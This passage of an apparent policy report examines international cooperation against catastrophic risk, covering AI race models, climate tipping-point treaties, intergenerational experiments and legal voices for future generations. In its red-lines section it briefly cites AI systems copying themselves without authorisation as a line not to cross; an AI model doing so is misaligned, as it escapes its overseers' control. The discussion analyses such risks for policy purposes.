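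If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can keep to the safe pace, and racing regardless is no longer a stable strategy. In between, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. This middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible AI progress, α is how quickly a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β is how quickly it shrinks with its rival's. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

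Hidden progress makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it makes restraint easier. In their model, teams choose only once, so a team that sees a rival close behind can only cut corners on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can punish it. Real developers can also respond to each other, so the newer model seems the better guide on this point. But it assumes that firms always know where the safety threshold is, which is the case favourable to cooperation in Barrett's theory.

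Other models differ on whether a larger catastrophe would restrain anyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. If a rival is going to deploy its AI anyway, the disaster would hit both sides whoever caused it. The loss is then the same whether a side goes first or second, so it does not affect the choice between them. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that restraint can hold if the loss from a disaster would exceed what the first mover would gain. According to Tan, they model the choice before the race begins, whereas he models a race already under way.

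In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race between two states in which the prospect of catastrophe can lead to cooperation but doesn't always. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be. If both think it would be bad enough, both pause. If they think it would be less bad, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

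The main dispute is whether one side's restraint makes the world safer. It does if the other side would stop in response, but much less so if the other side would keep racing.

### Disagreement about the danger

Barrett's result that uncertainty about the damage doesn't hinder cooperation depends on everyone estimating the damage in the same way, which people in the AI debate don't do. Roussel and colleagues cite figures from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. According to GCSP's commentary, governments increasingly agree about the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons, but loss of control is the most debated of the four risks it discusses.

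In the chip game, disagreement about the risk can prevent cooperation even when the threshold is exactly 150. A student who thought the €15 loss less than 35 percent likely would buy nothing. If two of the ten students thought so, the other eight could still reach 150 and would gain by doing it. If three thought so, the other seven would fall short, because each can buy only 20 chips. If one of two leading AI states doubted the risk, there might be nobody able to make up for its lack of effort.

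Free-riders can also use disagreement as an excuse. A student who pretended to doubt the danger, and persuaded the others to cover the shortfall, would gain €6. Joint research might persuade honest sceptics. It would help less when uncertainty is shared, because two governments can agree about the odds and still each prefer that the other hold back.

### Red lines and warning incidents

If there is no clear natural threshold, governments could try to set one. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives examples of "red lines" that AI systems must not cross, including copying themselves without authorisation and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. According to i-HLS's *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI ‘Red Lines’ by 2026*, more than 200 prominent people have asked governments to reach a binding agreement on such lines by the end of 2026.

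A red line could help states that would stop if they trusted each other, because it marks where to stop. But it doesn't remove the temptation to defect in a prisoners' dilemma, since a state that goes slightly past an agreed line suffers no sudden loss. The 2°C limit on warming has had this weakness. Barrett joked that a doomsday machine set to go off at a certain level of greenhouse gases would solve the climate problem.

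Other states could impose a milder penalty. Fudenberg and Koh describe a strategy in which both firms keep to the safe pace until either breaks it, and then both race permanently. That threat can sustain restraint, but it is open to Barrett's older objection that both sides would rather forgive a breach and start again. It also depends on prompt detection, because at intermediate levels of risk, restraint fails if a firm can hide its progress for too long. Compliance with compute limits may be easier to observe than compliance with a ban on self-replication, since others might discover self-replication only after it had happened. But compute is a much rougher guide to danger.

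A serious accident might prompt cooperation that a forecast cannot. Chatham House (2026) argues that an AI crisis could create a brief opportunity for cooperation, and points out that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to agreement on nuclear safety norms. Tan expects such warnings to fail because the prize for winning would remain. Chernobyl is an encouraging precedent for agreeing on safety rules, but not for halting AI development, because the nuclear norms did not require states to give up nuclear power.

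An accident would probably reveal more about how bad the damage could be than about where the threshold lies. Barrett similarly points out that early-warning signals in the climate can miss a real threshold or indicate a false one, and that they appear only when the threshold is already close. Rival governments might also draw different lessons from the same accident. If one slowed down after an accident in its own laboratories, the other might see a chance to catch up.

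## What happens to future generations when only living governments bargain?

Barrett's theory is about whether countries will join a treaty and keep it. Maggi and Staiger assume that all countries will, to isolate the problem Gardiner stressed, that people not yet born cannot take part in the bargaining.

The model distinguishes three externalities from a country's carbon emissions: horizontal harm to people now living in other countries, vertical harm to the country's own descendants, and diagonal harm to other countries' descendants. A treaty can deal directly only with horizontal harm, because only then can both sides negotiate. A government that suffers from its neighbour's emissions can offer money or a matching cut in return for lower ones, but someone born in 2090 can't offer today's negotiators anything.

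### Two countries and two generations

Suppose an act benefits one country by 5 units, but harms that country and its only neighbour by 2 units each now and 2 units each in the next generation.

| Whose gains and losses count | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The acting country today | 5 − 2 = 3 | The country acts |
| Both countries today | 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 | A treaty still permits the act |
| Both countries in both generations | 5 − 2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −3 | The act is a loss |

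The treaty permits the act because the first country can pay its neighbour 2 in compensation and still gain 1, but nobody compensates the next generation.

This assumes that the living care nothing for their descendants. If each country instead weights its own descendants' losses by w, the treaty's sum becomes 1 − 4w, so the two governments will forbid the act if w is above one quarter. A country deciding alone gets 3 − 2w, which is positive even if it values its descendants as much as itself. The treaty does better because each government counts its own descendants' losses, so together they count the losses of all descendants. It can therefore reduce vertical and diagonal harm indirectly.

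The amount of concern required depends on the act. If the act gained the first country 7 instead of 5, it would still cause a net loss of 1, but the treaty would forbid it only if w were above three quarters. Governments that care moderately about their descendants will therefore forbid the most damaging acts but permit some that do less net harm.

### When all countries face the same brink

In Maggi and Staiger's model, carbon builds up from one generation to the next and does steadily growing damage. If the stock passes a known threshold, which they call the brink, civilisation collapses. They first assume that each generation cares only about itself.

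A country acting alone emits until the benefit of one more unit falls to λ, the damage that unit does to its own living citizens. Under a treaty among M countries, each stops when the benefit falls to Mλ. Maggi and Staiger compare both outcomes with the choice of an imaginary planner who also counts future people and would stop at Mλ / (1 − δ(1 − ρ)), where δ is the weight the planner gives each generation relative to the one before, and ρ is the share of carbon that disappears naturally in each generation.

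Suppose there are two countries, a tenth of the carbon disappears in each generation, and δ is five ninths. A country acting alone then counts a quarter of the damage that the planner counts, and a treaty counts half. Suppose also that every doubling of emissions brings the same extra benefit, that a country acting alone emits 10 units, and that the brink is at a stock of 80. Their formulas then give these results:

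| Who decides | Emissions per country before the brink | When the stock reaches 80 | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country alone | 10 | Fifth generation | 80 |
| A treaty among the living | 5 | Sixteenth generation | 80 |
| A planner who counts future people | 2.5 | Never | 50 |

Without a treaty, no country cuts emissions until the world reaches the brink. Each country then has to cut from 10 units to 4, the highest level that keeps the stock from rising further. Countries do this without enforcement, as in Barrett's theory, because a country that crossed a known threshold would destroy itself along with the rest. This averts catastrophe but leaves every later generation poorer, since it has to limit each country to 4 units and live in a climate at the edge of disaster. Maggi and Staiger liken the activist Greta Thunberg's generation to the one that reaches the brink.

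The treaty helps later generations, although its members consider only themselves. It delays the brink by eleven generations, and when the world reaches it, emissions fall only from 5 to 4. The planner allows each country 2.5 units, but people are better off than at the brink because the climate is much less damaged. If the brink were above 100, the treaty would be enough to avoid it. If it were below 50, even the planner would let the world reach it, though later and without a sudden fall in living standards.

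Compared with the treaty, the planner's policy makes earlier generations worse off to help later ones, so a government that represents only the living has no selfish reason to adopt it.

Once the world is at the brink, a treaty can at most help countries settle on the rescue. Maggi and Staiger suggest that the change from Kyoto's binding targets to Paris's voluntary pledges might mean the world is approaching this point. Harstad instead attributes the change to more large economies having come to matter. His explanation seems more plausible, because countries at the brink should be making drastic cuts, and they are not.

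The late rescue also requires the harm to arrive soon enough to frighten those who cause it. In a longer version of their paper, Maggi and Staiger consider tipping points that start an unstoppable process whose worst effects come several generations later. A generation that cared nothing for its descendants would cross such a threshold. One that cared a little would stop if it thought the loss would be infinite, but if the loss were finite, it would stop only if it cared enough. The rescue can also fail if too many governments deny that the brink exists, just as a few sceptics could make the group fail in the chip game.

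### When vulnerable countries reach the brink first

Rising seas would overwhelm the Maldives long before they threatened Switzerland, so Maggi and Staiger also consider countries with different collapse thresholds. When a country collapses, its people suffer a large loss and move elsewhere, at some cost to the countries that receive them. Without a treaty, the other countries weigh only the cost of receiving refugees against the cost of cutting their own emissions. If refugees cost them nothing, they let one country after another collapse until only the most resilient is left. This can happen even when the thresholds are almost the same, as long as no country can offset the others' emissions by itself.

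The cost of hosting refugees can end the sequence of collapses. Each collapse concentrates people in fewer countries, so the next one would send more refugees to fewer hosts, who therefore have more reason to prevent it. This makes the first country to reach its brink the least likely to get help.

Under a treaty, living governments also take into account the loss to the collapsing country's own people. At least as many countries survive with a treaty as without one, but some may still collapse. A country that the treaty saves may have to pay the others for their cuts, which a small, poor country might be unable to afford. Maggi and Staiger note that rich countries could pay poor ones in a model where countries differ in more ways.

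The planner would often save more countries than the treaty, but sometimes fewer. Every later generation has to limit its emissions to keep a country from collapsing. If the country collapses, the generation alive at the time bears the loss and later ones are free to emit more. A planner who gives more weight to the future might therefore let the country collapse. This result requires the losses to fall mainly on one generation, which is hard to believe when a people has lost its country permanently.

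Countries can also protect themselves, for example by building sea walls. Maggi and Staiger point out that this may harm others, because a country that suffers less from warming has less reason to limit its emissions.

### Leaving the rescue to the next generation

When Maggi and Staiger assume that parents care about their children, most of these results still hold, and living standards fall less steeply at the brink. But this assumption also creates a new temptation, which they call the dynamic free-rider effect.

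Suppose two countries expect to reach the brink in the next generation, and no carbon disappears naturally. Each extra unit one country emits now will force a one-unit cut in the next generation. The two countries will share that cut, so the emitting country's children will bear only half of it. Both countries may therefore emit more than they would with no brink ahead. In the two-generation version of the model, though, they never emit more than they would if parents cared nothing for their children.

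Maggi and Staiger also simulated four generations. In some cases, the early generations kept their emissions down so that their descendants would not face this temptation. In others, the first generation emitted more because it expected the second to hold back. A more resilient country can rely on a weaker one to save itself by making sacrifices. A treaty can restrain this behavior because the countries that would exploit each other's future efforts exist at the same time.

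A government that wants to protect later generations also has to rely on its successors. In *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, a research review, Sprinz and Tørstad (2026) identify time inconsistency as a persistent problem. A policy is time-inconsistent if a government does best to promise it now but will do better to abandon it when the time comes to act. A cabinet can easily announce deep emissions cuts for 2050 because another cabinet will have to make them.

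### Experiments with successive generations

Experiments can partly show how much weight people give to those who come after them. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues devised a game in which groups of five represented successive generations. The first group received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 percent chance of another. Because later groups could neither reward nor punish earlier ones, a selfish player would always take 20.

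Most players were not selfish, as 68 percent took 10 units or fewer, but a minority who took far more than their share was usually enough to empty the pool. Of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four were still full, and none lasted to the fourth generation.

In another version, each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived in every generation. The vote let three moderate players overrule two greedy ones. It also seems to have reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did, since the share who proposed 10 units or fewer rose to 88 percent. Voting still worked fairly well when Hauser and colleagues demanded more restraint by lowering the safe limit, though each ten-unit reduction lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points.

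Voting failed when it did not bind everyone. In a third version, three of the five players had to follow the median of their own proposals, while the other two took as much as they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, only 1.5 percent of these pools lasted fifteen generations, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound all five. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol.

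In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet and colleagues (2013) had players contribute to a group target and varied when the benefits would arrive. Meeting the target protected a further reward, which players received the next day in one version and several weeks later in another. In a third version, the experimenters spent the reward money on planting trees, which would benefit people decades later. Every group in the third version missed the target. The delay of several weeks had a weaker effect.

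These results are fairly consistent. Many people will give something up for strangers who come later, but when everyone decides separately, they seldom give up enough to protect those strangers. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, found that letting members of a generation punish each other helped only partly.

A binding vote can sustain cooperation even when the threshold is uncertain. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, ran a similar game with 415 people recruited online. The safe limit was 40 units, but they told some groups only that it lay between 30 and 50. Voting kept cooperation high either way. Without a vote, groups often emptied the pool whether or not they knew the limit. These results are compatible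 with Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that uncertainty destroyed cooperation, because their players had a selfish reason to cooperate when they knew the threshold, and uncertainty removed it. In the game with generations, players had no selfish reason to cooperate even when they knew the threshold.

The experiments are more encouraging about national politics than about treaties, because a parliament can bind a reluctant minority of its citizens but a majority of states cannot bind a state that refuses to join. As in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, the players also acted for themselves rather than for a country, and the stakes were small.

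### What does the national interest include?

The worked example treats a government's concern for foreigners and descendants as a fixed number, but in politics people argue about how large it should be. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, which Jenny Xiao wrote as a doctoral student at Columbia University, compares the views of three schools of international relations on cooperation.

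Realists think that states have to look after their own survival and so care about relative gains. A state may refuse an arms agreement that makes it safer if the agreement helps its rival more. Neoliberal institutionalists think that states care more about their own gains, and that institutions can make cooperation last by punishing cheats and linking issues, so that a state that broke an arms agreement might face higher tariffs. Constructivists think that the national interest itself changes with ideas and norms. Great powers of the nineteenth century often saw holding colonies as part of their national interest, but few states today would defend colonialism on those grounds.

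Xiao criticises her field for defining the national interest narrowly, as military and economic strength, which encourages governments to think about the short term. Even the well-known argument that nuclear weapons make war unwinnable is based on the harm to the countries at war, not to humanity. But she advises working with states as they are. She recommends measures that reduce their power as little as possible, and efforts to change norms and involve companies, laboratories and scientists in cooperation.

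In a related talk, she says that governments have moral obligations both to their nation and to humanity as a whole, and that how they balance the two affects their willingness to cooperate. To include both obligations in the worked example, suppose the acting country values its own descendants as much as its living citizens, and gives foreigners, living and unborn, a weight of v. Its sum is then 5 − 2 − 2 − 4v, or 1 − 4v, so it will refrain without a treaty if v is above one quarter. Moral concern for foreigners can thus partly substitute for a treaty, though a government may find it hard to act on that concern if it expects its rivals to take advantage of its restraint.

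### The case from present people's interests

Governments may have reason to do much more to prevent catastrophes than they do now, even if they don't care about future people. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies a large increase in prevention. They address the argument to longtermists, people particularly concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well.

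Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk over a century at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. They combine these figures into a risk of about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk stays constant. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

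They propose a set of measures that includes vaccine development, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They estimate that it would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefits, on cautious assumptions, work out as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| American lives saved on average | 181,500 |
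| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive today | $517 billion |

The government values lives this way when it regulates transport, and $7 million is at the low end of the range it uses. With the government's main figure, a lower discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

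The reduction in risk is the weakest number, because it rests on a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley argue that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of a thousand worlds like ours. On their cautious assumptions, the benefits to living Americans would no longer cover the cost if the reduction were below about 0.08 percentage points. Their evidence is firmer for pandemics, since COVID-19 may have cost the United States $16 trillion, and that alone could justify the spending on pandemic prevention.

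They also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of permanent disaster by almost as much as one devoted to the far future. The best measures serve both aims, and further spending achieves less and less. Refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation are an exception, because they would save few people alive today. But voters may be willing to pay something for their moral commitments. If Americans gave an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects.

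Shulman and Thornley blame governments' limited action on the psychological barriers that Wiener describes and the lack of reward for anyone who works to prevent a catastrophe, more than on neglect of future people. Free-riding also matters. On their cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

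### If the danger from AI is near

Most of the AI risk forecasts that Shulman and Thornley use date from 2020 to 2022. In one, machine learning researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. AI has advanced rapidly since then, so if the danger is real, it is probably closer than it seemed then. Ord's 10 percent risk estimate, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 percent per decade. If all the risk fell within the next twenty years, it would be about 5 percent per decade, and most people alive today would be exposed to it.

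When a danger arrives soon, the harm falls on people alive today instead of their descendants. In the worked example, suppose the act immediately costs each country 4. A treaty among the living would forbid it, because the two countries together would lose 3 (5 − 4 − 4 = −3). But a country acting alone would still gain 1 (5 − 4). A near danger can therefore remove the conflict between generations without resolving the one between countries.

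People may also take more care of a future they might live to see. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave players a 50 percent chance of passing a shared resource on to themselves instead of to strangers. This increased cooperation, except when the players heard recordings of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suspect that the noise made the group seem larger and a personal benefit seem less likely.

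Some of the conflict between generations would remain even if the danger were near. The slower harms that Willis and colleagues describe might be most severe after today's leaders have died. The living would also receive many of AI's early benefits, including new medicines. Suppose that a pause in AI development would lower the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point, but would also delay cures that would have saved 2 percent of the people now alive. Among people now alive, the pause would on average lead to more deaths than it prevented, but it could easily be worthwhile if we also count everyone who might be born later.

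## Can an agreement give future generations a voice or a legal claim?

People not yet born can't bargain, but governments could appoint someone to speak for them or accept a legal duty to consider their interests. Either would help only if it led governments to give later generations more weight.

The best-known legal account of what we owe future generations comes from Edith Brown Weiss, a law professor at Georgetown University. Weiss (2008), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, imagines a generation that doesn't know where in history it will live. Such a generation would want every generation to pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it. Weiss calls this intergenerational equity and derives three principles from it. Under the principle of options, each generation should conserve the diversity of nature and culture, so that later people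 can meet their needs in their own way. Under the principle of quality, it should leave the environment, on balance, as good as it found it. Under the principle of access, it should share the use of this inheritance fairly, including with poor people alive today.

Under Weiss's standard, some warming may be acceptable if it is slow and later generations receive the means to adapt. She doesn't ask people to prevent all change, or to make unreasonable sacrifices for needs they can't predict. Her standard is still demanding, because even the planner who counts future people in Maggi and Staiger's example lets carbon build up, and each generation would have to compensate its successors with something else of value.

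She also thinks future people should have rights. If governments have only duties to future people, they may treat those duties as generosity, whereas rights would make governments consider a decision from the point of view of those who will live with it.

### What international law recognises

International law has moved towards Weiss's principle but has not gone as far as recognising that future generations have rights. The main documents are the United Nations climate convention, the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, the Declaration on Future Generations and the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change.

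| Document | Who adopted it | Does it bind? | What a future person's representative could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention, 1992 | States, nearly all of which have joined | Yes, but its clause on future generations is only a guiding principle | Argue that states should interpret their other climate duties with later generations in mind |
| Maastricht Principles, 2023 | Human rights experts | No | Borrow the arguments in court or in negotiations |
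| Declaration on Future Generations, 2024 | United Nations member states, by consensus | No | Remind governments of their pledges, especially at a review in 2028 |
| Advisory opinion, 2025 | The Court's judges, unanimously | No, though it interprets duties that do | Cite it in national courts, or support a vulnerable state's claim |

In the UN climate convention, states agreed that they "should protect the climate system for the benefit of present and future generations". The International Court of Justice held in its advisory opinion on climate change that this principle guides how the treaty's duties are interpreted but is not a separate duty.

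Young people in the Pacific islands campaigned for six years to obtain the ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change, according to *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change* (Lalonde, 2026). The General Assembly explicitly asked the court about the legal consequences for people of future generations. The judges described intergenerational equity much as Weiss does, with living people as trustees for those who come later. They said governments must have "due regard" for future generations' interests when deciding how to meet their climate duties, but that this consideration can't displace existing law or go beyond it. They also held that individuals can bring a claim against a state only where a treaty or other legal instrument entitles them to.

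Due regard could still become useful because, as Foster suggests in *Due Regard for Future Generations*, it may include a duty to analyse the interests of the people concerned. A representative could then challenge a government that approved a project without such an analysis.

The opinion may do more for future people through the duties states owe each other. A state that breaches its climate obligations may have to stop, promise not to repeat the breach and pay for the damage. If a low-lying country won such a case, its later inhabitants would benefit too. Lalonde, who was a plaintiff in a climate case against Canada, objects that courts usually act only after some of the harm has happened. This limitation is serious for climate change and worse for sudden catastrophes, which might give courts no chance to intervene.

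The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) go much further. They argue that future people already have human rights, because no human rights treaty limits its protection to people now alive. Under the Principles, states must therefore avoid conduct that they should foresee will create a substantial risk of violating those rights. Anyone proposing a dangerous activity must show that it is safe enough, and larger threats require stronger proof. The Principles also treat giving less value to future lives as discrimination, which would rule out the common practice of discounting benefits to later generations.

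These would be powerful rules against catastrophic risks if states accepted them. However, the drafters describe the Principles as partly a statement of existing law and partly a development of it. Lawrence and Reder (2025) argued that the Court should interpret intergenerational equity as requiring states to protect future people's human rights, but the Court did not adopt the Principles' central claim.

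In the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), governments promised to safeguard the "needs and interests" of people not yet born, but did not give them rights. The governments also pledged to reduce the risks of emerging technologies. That is more relevant to someone trying to stop a dangerous AI project than the Court's opinion on climate change, but no one can enforce the pledge.

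### Claims in national courts

National constitutions offer a firmer basis for a claim. *Protecting Future People's Future* (Alemanno, 2024) reports that 81 of the world's 196 constitutions mentioned future generations in 2021, compared with no more than a dozen until the 1970s. Twenty-eight of the 81 impose a duty on the state.

Germany's constitution has required the state to protect the environment for future generations since 1994. In 2021, the Constitutional Court ruled on complaints brought mostly by young Germans and found the country's climate law inadequate because it put off too many emissions cuts until after 2030. The court feared that people would then have to give up a great deal very quickly. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55 to 65 percent.

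This is good evidence that a legal claim can change policy. But the complainants were alive, and they succeeded because delay threatened their own future freedom. The legal scholar Burgers notes in *The future generation* that only people who exist can go to court, and that judges often mention future generations but rarely rely on their rights. Young claimants are therefore useful proxies for people born soon after them, but less useful for people born in 2200.

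### The envoy the United Nations has not appointed

A representative could argue for future generations before governments make a decision, rather than suing afterwards. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a special envoy for this purpose in 2021. In the 2024 Declaration, governments only took "note" of the proposal. Weeks later, a senior official said Guterres would appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks".

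The UN Secretary-General had still not appointed the envoy for future generations by August 2026, according to *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026). Staff had prepared terms of reference and a budget, but in June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page that tracks progress on the promise, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of reforms and a shortage of money. SOIF, a group campaigning for the envoy, suggests in *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* that donations could pay for the post. That might bypass the budget committee, but it would make the envoy depend on donors.

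Researchers at the Blavatnik School of Government proposed a permanent forum on future generations to work alongside the envoy. Governments agreed instead to a single high-level meeting, in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. Meanwhile, Jamaica and the Netherlands have brought together a group of states to press for action. Guterres's office has the task of setting up a network of staff across the UN who are responsible for future generations.

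The European Union has moved faster, with the European Commission adopting a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026, under a named commissioner. The Commission will publish a progress report in early 2028, in time for the United Nations meeting. But much of the strategy concerns housing, education and jobs for young people rather than protecting people not yet born from catastrophe.

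### Ways to represent people who don't yet exist

An envoy is one of the weaker options. In *Global Climate Governance, Short-Termism, and the Vulnerability of Future Generations*, the political theorist Caney (2022) reviews ten proposals for global bodies. He suggests judging them by their effectiveness, their political legitimacy, their effects on the freedom and fair treatment of people alive today, and whether governments could be persuaded to adopt them. The table below includes some of these proposals and other designs.

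| Design | Example or proposal | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian or ombudsperson | Malta's 1992 proposal for a United Nations guardian | Argue for later generations wherever a decision could seriously affect them | Governments can ignore the advice or refuse to pay for it |
| Reserved seats or votes | A seat for future people on the Security Council | Change decisions directly, if the seat has a vote | Existing members would have to give up some power |
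| Mandatory long-term impact assessment | The European Commission's "Youth Check" on major proposals, extended to the unborn | Make officials examine distant effects before they decide | Officials may assess their own plans too kindly, or go ahead anyway |
| Scientific body with a duty to report | The United Nations climate panel, the IPCC | Give every government the same account of the danger | Governments need not act on the report |
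| Trust fund | Norway's fund for its oil revenue | Leave later people money with which to adapt | Money can't make up for an irreversible catastrophe |

The most powerful designs are the hardest to obtain. A new Security Council seat would require an amendment to the United Nations Charter, which any of the five permanent members can block. A secretary-general can usually appoint an envoy much more easily, but even that has failed so far.

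Impact assessments and scientific reports seem the most practical features to write into a treaty. They leave the decision with governments but make it harder for them to claim ignorance. If the Court's "due regard" comes to require an analysis of future interests, an assessment would also give a representative something specific to contest. Neither feature would do much to restrain a government that understands the danger and accepts it.

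### Finland, Wales and the evidence of effect

Caney points out that no one has tried any of his global proposals, so the best evidence comes from national bodies. Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future, made up of members of parliament, in 1993. The committee replies to a report on the future that the government submits once each term. It rarely handles legislation, so it is more likely to influence what politicians discuss than how they vote on a bill.

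Wales went further with a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. An independent commissioner can review their work and make recommendations. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow these unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to meet the aim. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. Her opposition may have influenced the decision, but the first minister cited the cost, and many other people had campaigned against the road, so it's hard to know whether the government would have cancelled it without her.

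Such bodies can also be short-lived. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 but appointed no successor when the first one's term ended in 2006. Hungary created an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then downgraded the post to deputy ombudsman in 2012.

Alemanno concludes that practice falls far short of the promises made to future generations. He finds the existing measures scattered and marginal, and blames a lack of political will. He also criticises them for concentrating on climate change when other long-term risks, including AI, need similar attention. He argues that the measures have failed because environmental quality and social equity have kept declining. That shows the measures have not been enough, but the decline might have been worse without them. He recommends combining several measures, which sounds sensible but is equally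 untested.

### Who would hold a proxy to account?

A representative of people not yet born isn't accountable to them, because they can't dismiss a bad representative. Malta's delegation answered this objection in 1992 by saying that societies already appoint guardians for children and others who can't protect their own interests. The comparison is imperfect because a court can remove a child's guardian, and the child will eventually be able to complain.

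The Mary Robinson Foundation, a climate charity, preferred a commission to a single guardian. A commission could include members from rich and poor countries, which would make it harder for one person's view of the future to prevail, or for the commission to protect future people at the expense of the poorest alive today. Limiting a proxy's powers also helps, because an official who can only demand reasons needs less of a democratic mandate than one who can veto a law.

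Proxies also have to guess what future people will want. Alemanno notes that any attempt to define their interests will reflect a present-day perspective. Weiss's answer is to keep future generations' options open, which works well against the worst risks, since the collapse of civilisation would frustrate almost any set of values. It works less well for choices that involve both large risks and benefits. One proxy might oppose a powerful new technology because it could cause a disaster, while another might support it because later generations would be healthier and richer.

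### Would anyone have been wronged?

A deeper objection is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Major policies change where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children. If governments choose a policy that depletes the planet, most of the people alive two centuries later would never have been born under a more careful one. As long as their lives are worth living, they can't say that the depletion made them worse off, so it is hard to say whose rights the governments violated.

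One reply is that rights need not depend on such a comparison. If everyone is entitled to clean water, people who inherit poisoned rivers lack something they are entitled to, even if they would not have existed without the factories that poisoned the rivers. Weiss's principle also avoids much of the problem, because it compares the planet's condition when a generation receives it with its condition when that generation passes it on, whoever its successors turn out to be.

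Extinction is harder to address through the rights of future generations. The Maastricht Principles define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist". If humanity died out, there would be no such people, so under this definition extinction would violate no future person's rights, although it would violate the rights of everyone it killed. A duty of trusteeship covers this loss better. *The Planetary Trust* (Weiss, 1984) describes such a duty as one towards the human species. An agreement meant to prevent extinction should therefore impose duties on living people and not rely only on the rights of future generations.

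### If powerful states take no notice

None of this helps if the states that cause most of the danger ignore it. In May 2026, the General Assembly backed the Court's opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, but the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia voted against (UN Geneva, *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling*, 2026). Large emitters had already secured a weaker text, The Jordan Times reported (*UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations*, 2026).

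Supporters can reply that non-binding texts sometimes gain force later, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, and that national judges can use the Court's reasoning even if their government voted against it. But this takes time and depends on independent courts. The German government changed its law because it accepts the authority of its own Constitutional Court. A representative of future generations would find it much harder to get a similar result where judges can't overrule the government.

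## Which treaty features go with results, and how good is the evidence?

A binding treaty is harder to ignore than a declaration, but it may not change what governments do. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, and his colleagues published the broadest study so far of whether treaties work. They concluded, in the words of their title, that "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects".

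The team combined the results of existing studies. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. His co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, but popular accounts sometimes confuse this figure with the total number in existence, which is more than 250,000. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*, for example, describes "a 2022 analysis of 250,000 agreements".

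An effect could be a change in anything the treaty was meant to improve, such as child labour or human rights ratings. To compare such different outcomes, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how far off the estimate could be by chance). A z-statistic above about 2 means chance alone would rarely produce such a result. It doesn't show how large the effect is, because a small change measured precisely can have a higher z-statistic than a large change measured roughly.

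The team also compared treaties with and without enforcement mechanisms, which Poirier defines as provisions for a court, committee or other legal authority to impose a specific sanction. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman give financial penalties and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. The main findings all have other possible explanations.

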